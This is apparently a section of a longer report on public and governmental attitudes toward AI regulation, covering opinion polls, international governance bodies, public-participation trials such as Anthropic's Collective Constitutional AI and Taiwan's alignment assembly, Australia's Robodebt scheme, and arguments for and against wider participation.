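Support for AI regulation among Americans is broad and growing. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* found that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) as well as Democrats (74 percent).

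The share of people concerned about too little regulation depends on how the question is asked. Pew found that about six in ten adults worried more about too little regulation than too much. In another national survey that Stanford HAI cites, 41 percent expected federal regulation not to go far enough, 27 percent expected it to go too far, and many were unsure. People who haven't thought much about a subject may pick a side unless the pollster offers "no opinion" as a choice.

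A University of Maryland survey (2025) tested whether Americans' support for AI regulation survives a counterargument. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured five regulatory proposals then before Congress and an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. So the public doesn't prefer regulation simply because it hasn't heard the market argument against it.

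Navigator Research also asked whom people trust to regulate AI, and independent experts outside both government and the industry came first. This is awkward for critics who want to replace expert judgment with public judgment, because the public apparently wants experts, specifically independent ones, to do the job. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of the Americans interviewed had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator's respondents may not consider an evaluator independent if it relies on a lab's permission or on donors who own the lab's shares.

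Policymakers are the hardest group to compare with the public, since few surveys have asked them the same questions. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that local officials' support for regulation rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Those officials don't write federal AI policy, and their answers are now old. State legislators seem less certain. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous survey of Ohio's General Assembly in March, in which members were divided or undecided about how to regulate AI and who should do it, though only 40 of the 132 members answered.

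Undecided legislators are the most likely to need a briefing, and whoever briefs them can have a lot of influence. This explains information capture better than it explains any clash between experts and the public, who mostly both want more regulation. In the United States, the larger gap is between both groups and a White House that has preferred voluntary agreements. Politicians can tolerate this gap because voters care more about other things. Navigator's respondents wanted the president and Congress to give AI more priority, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy.

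The same gap appears abroad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that citizens generally put safety before innovation, public oversight before self-regulation by companies, and international rules before national ones. It concludes that current policy is often "out of sync" with these preferences. The strength of each preference varied by country and by the use of AI. American voters, for example, were almost evenly split on international rules in a Fox News poll of May 2026, with 51 percent in favour of coordinating with other countries and 49 percent against. About six in ten Democrats were in favour, while about six in ten Republicans were against.

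### Countries without a seat

Surveys like these mostly cover countries that already have some say over AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, covered seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had joined none.

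The count shows which countries took part but doesn't measure what they gained by it. It also leaves out the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, its agency for education and culture, adopted in 2021. A country could have adopted that recommendation and still be among the 118. But the recommendation isn't binding, and the initiatives those 118 countries took no part in were the ones that most interested governments with large AI industries.

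Many more countries are now included. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to inform countries about AI, made up of 40 experts with no more than two from any one country or employer. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, and scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. Only Paraguay and the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, voted against.

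India hosted the next summit in the AI series that same month, the first in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, compared with 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley. The Indian government focused mainly on access to AI and its use for development, while the British government had concentrated on catastrophic risk. Choosing a summit's theme is a form of agenda-setting, so in this case a new host did make a difference. The declaration is voluntary, so signatories can easily endorse it and then ignore it.

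A country can have a seat on a panel without having much influence over the text. Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with members nominated by about 30 governments, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Governments on the UN's climate panel, by contrast, approve the summary of each report line by line, which gives small countries and oil exporters alike real power over the wording. Bengio's arrangement protects the science from governments but leaves most of them as reviewers.

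The list of names at the front of a report doesn't show whether the Kenyan or Nigerian reviewers changed anything. To find out, someone would have to compare their comments with successive drafts, as researchers have done with European rules.

A government's seat also represents its people better in some countries than in others. Stanford HAI reports that 81 percent of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54 percent across the countries surveyed and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest share. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Many people outside Europe may therefore be fairly content for the EU to write rules without their own governments' involvement.

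### Trials of wider participation

Some companies and governments have tried asking ordinary people for decisions instead of opinions. Four trials differ a good deal in how they chose participants and in what happened afterwards:

| Trial | Participants | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot | One principle added to the rules for Claude 3 |
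| Taiwan's alignment assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, drawn from replies to 200,000 random text messages | Discussed AI, online fraud and false information | A fraud law that July with duties for advertising platforms |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Met over three weekends and wrote nine messages to European leaders | No binding result |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Judged a model's answers | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |

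Anthropic ran its trial with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. On the website Polis, participants submitted 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes on statements. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and turned the popular ones into a "constitution" (a list of principles for training a model). They then compared it with the one that Anthropic's staff had written. About half of the ideas overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

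The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. This counts against the common fear that public involvement makes a product worse. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it used only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The participants had no say over which of their ideas Anthropic kept. The exercise also covered only how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

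Taiwan's assembly came closer to changing a law. The digital ministry invited people by text message, picked a group that resembled the population, and had them deliberate online in small groups. The participants supported making platforms more responsible for the content they carry. In July 2024 the legislature passed a fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has presented the law as the assembly's result.

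The order of events fits that account, but a 2023 law in Taiwan had already imposed similar duties on investment advertisements, so officials had the idea before the assembly met. The participants may have helped extend the policy and made it easier to pass against the platforms' wishes, which would still be an achievement, though a smaller one than inventing it.

The Belgian panel began work in February 2024, two months after negotiators reached their deal on the EU's AI Act. The timing suited Belgium's turn in the presidency of the EU Council, but it meant that the panel's members, who broadly saw AI as a useful tool that people must keep under control, were advising on a law whose main terms were settled. If the most important stage comes before a draft exists, as one of Wei's interviewees said, the panel began years too late to influence it.

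OpenAI's 2025 survey found that participants mostly agreed with the rules the company had already written. Where they disagreed, OpenAI accepted some changes and rejected or postponed others. It published its reasons, so outsiders can see which changes it didn't adopt and why. The company still chose the questions and made every decision.

Voting, the oldest kind of participation, was probably also the most effective in 2026. When voters rejected data centres in November's ballot measures, nobody had to persuade a company or a ministry to take notice. However, a yes-or-no vote can't be used to write a safety test.

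### What welfare claimants knew

People affected by a system sometimes know something about it that its designers don't. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is among the best-documented examples. It used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but it raised the same question of whose evidence counts when a computer makes a decision.

From 2015 the Australian government compared the earnings that welfare claimants had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but where claimants didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

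Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July, when the Australian tax year starts, and December. The student then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The system would average the earnings over the whole tax year, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The student would then appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars of earnings while on benefits, and would receive a demand for repayment. The data were correct, but the method wrongly assumed that poor people have steady jobs, which anyone who had worked casual shifts could have pointed out.

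From early 2017, welfare claimants collected their stories on a website called Not My Debt, and welfare groups took up their cases. Officials treated the complaints as individual problems that claimants could fix by providing payslips, though many people no longer had payslips from years before. Some specialists had also noticed the problem. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in 2017 that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal the ruling, but it continued the practice.

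The rule changed only after claimants went to court. Deanna Amato, a claimant with legal aid lawyers, brought a case in which the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. Claimants had supplied accurate evidence for almost three years before anyone with power acted on it. Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice fits this delay well, though the government also had a strong motive not to listen because it wanted to save money.

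Residents near data centres are in a similar position today. AI Now Institute argues that when companies promise local jobs, they often don't separate permanent posts from temporary construction work. Residents can check how many jobs remain once the builders leave. AI Now credits local campaigns with pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. In Memphis, Tennessee, a community group has fought pollution from an xAI data centre near historically Black neighbourhoods that already had high rates of asthma and cancer. AI Now wants more such campaigns, so it has reason to pick successful ones. A fair count would also include towns that objected but got the data centre anyway, and towns that welcomed one.

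### The case against wider participation, and some answers

Self-selection is the most common complaint. Cosmos Institute warns that participatory sessions attract activists and professionals, which is true of open meetings, and the hostile volunteers in Loakman and Lin's survey illustrate the same problem. Choosing people by lot greatly reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it. Taiwan sent its texts to random numbers, but only a small fraction of recipients took part, and those interested in technology were presumably more likely to reply. Matching the group to the population by age and region doesn't correct for differences in enthusiasm. Even so, 450 people chosen this way are far less self-selected than the participants in most consultations, including the roughly 1,000 who commented on the EU's code of practice.

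Choosing representatives for a particular group is harder still. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving seven kinds of participants, from engineers to affected communities, a part in governing language models. Participants would be consulted on low-risk uses, citizens' panels would discuss medium-risk ones, and participants could veto decisions on high-risk ones. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that they have no clear method for deciding who legitimately speaks for a community. Without one, a veto could go to whoever organises first, which is how Stigler thought industries captured regulators.

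Deliberation also takes money and time. Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that some organisations may not be able to manage it, and their plan would take at least six years. A review under the June order lasts at most 30 days, and Belgium's panel needed three weekends just to agree on general messages, so no assembly could review each release. One could still decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, or which harms the tests should cover, because those decisions come up only every few years, and specialists could then do the testing.

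Some critics object that the public doesn't know enough. The forecasts partly support them, since people who expect slow progress may prepare for the wrong future. But participants can learn, and the Maryland survey found that majorities still favoured regulation after considering the argument against it. Officials can also lack relevant knowledge. Those who ran Robodebt understood the software but didn't know how casual workers earned their living.

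The most damaging objection comes from people who support participation but have watched it achieve nothing. A company that consults 1,000 people and adopts one of their principles gets good publicity while changing very little. The usual reply is that organisers should commit beforehand to answer every recommendation in public and give reasons for each refusal. OpenAI did some of this in 2025. Those reasons are useful to journalists and legislators, but the company still makes the decision. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that their framework has few ways to compel a powerful, unwilling AI company to take part, whereas Amato had a court with the power to compel.
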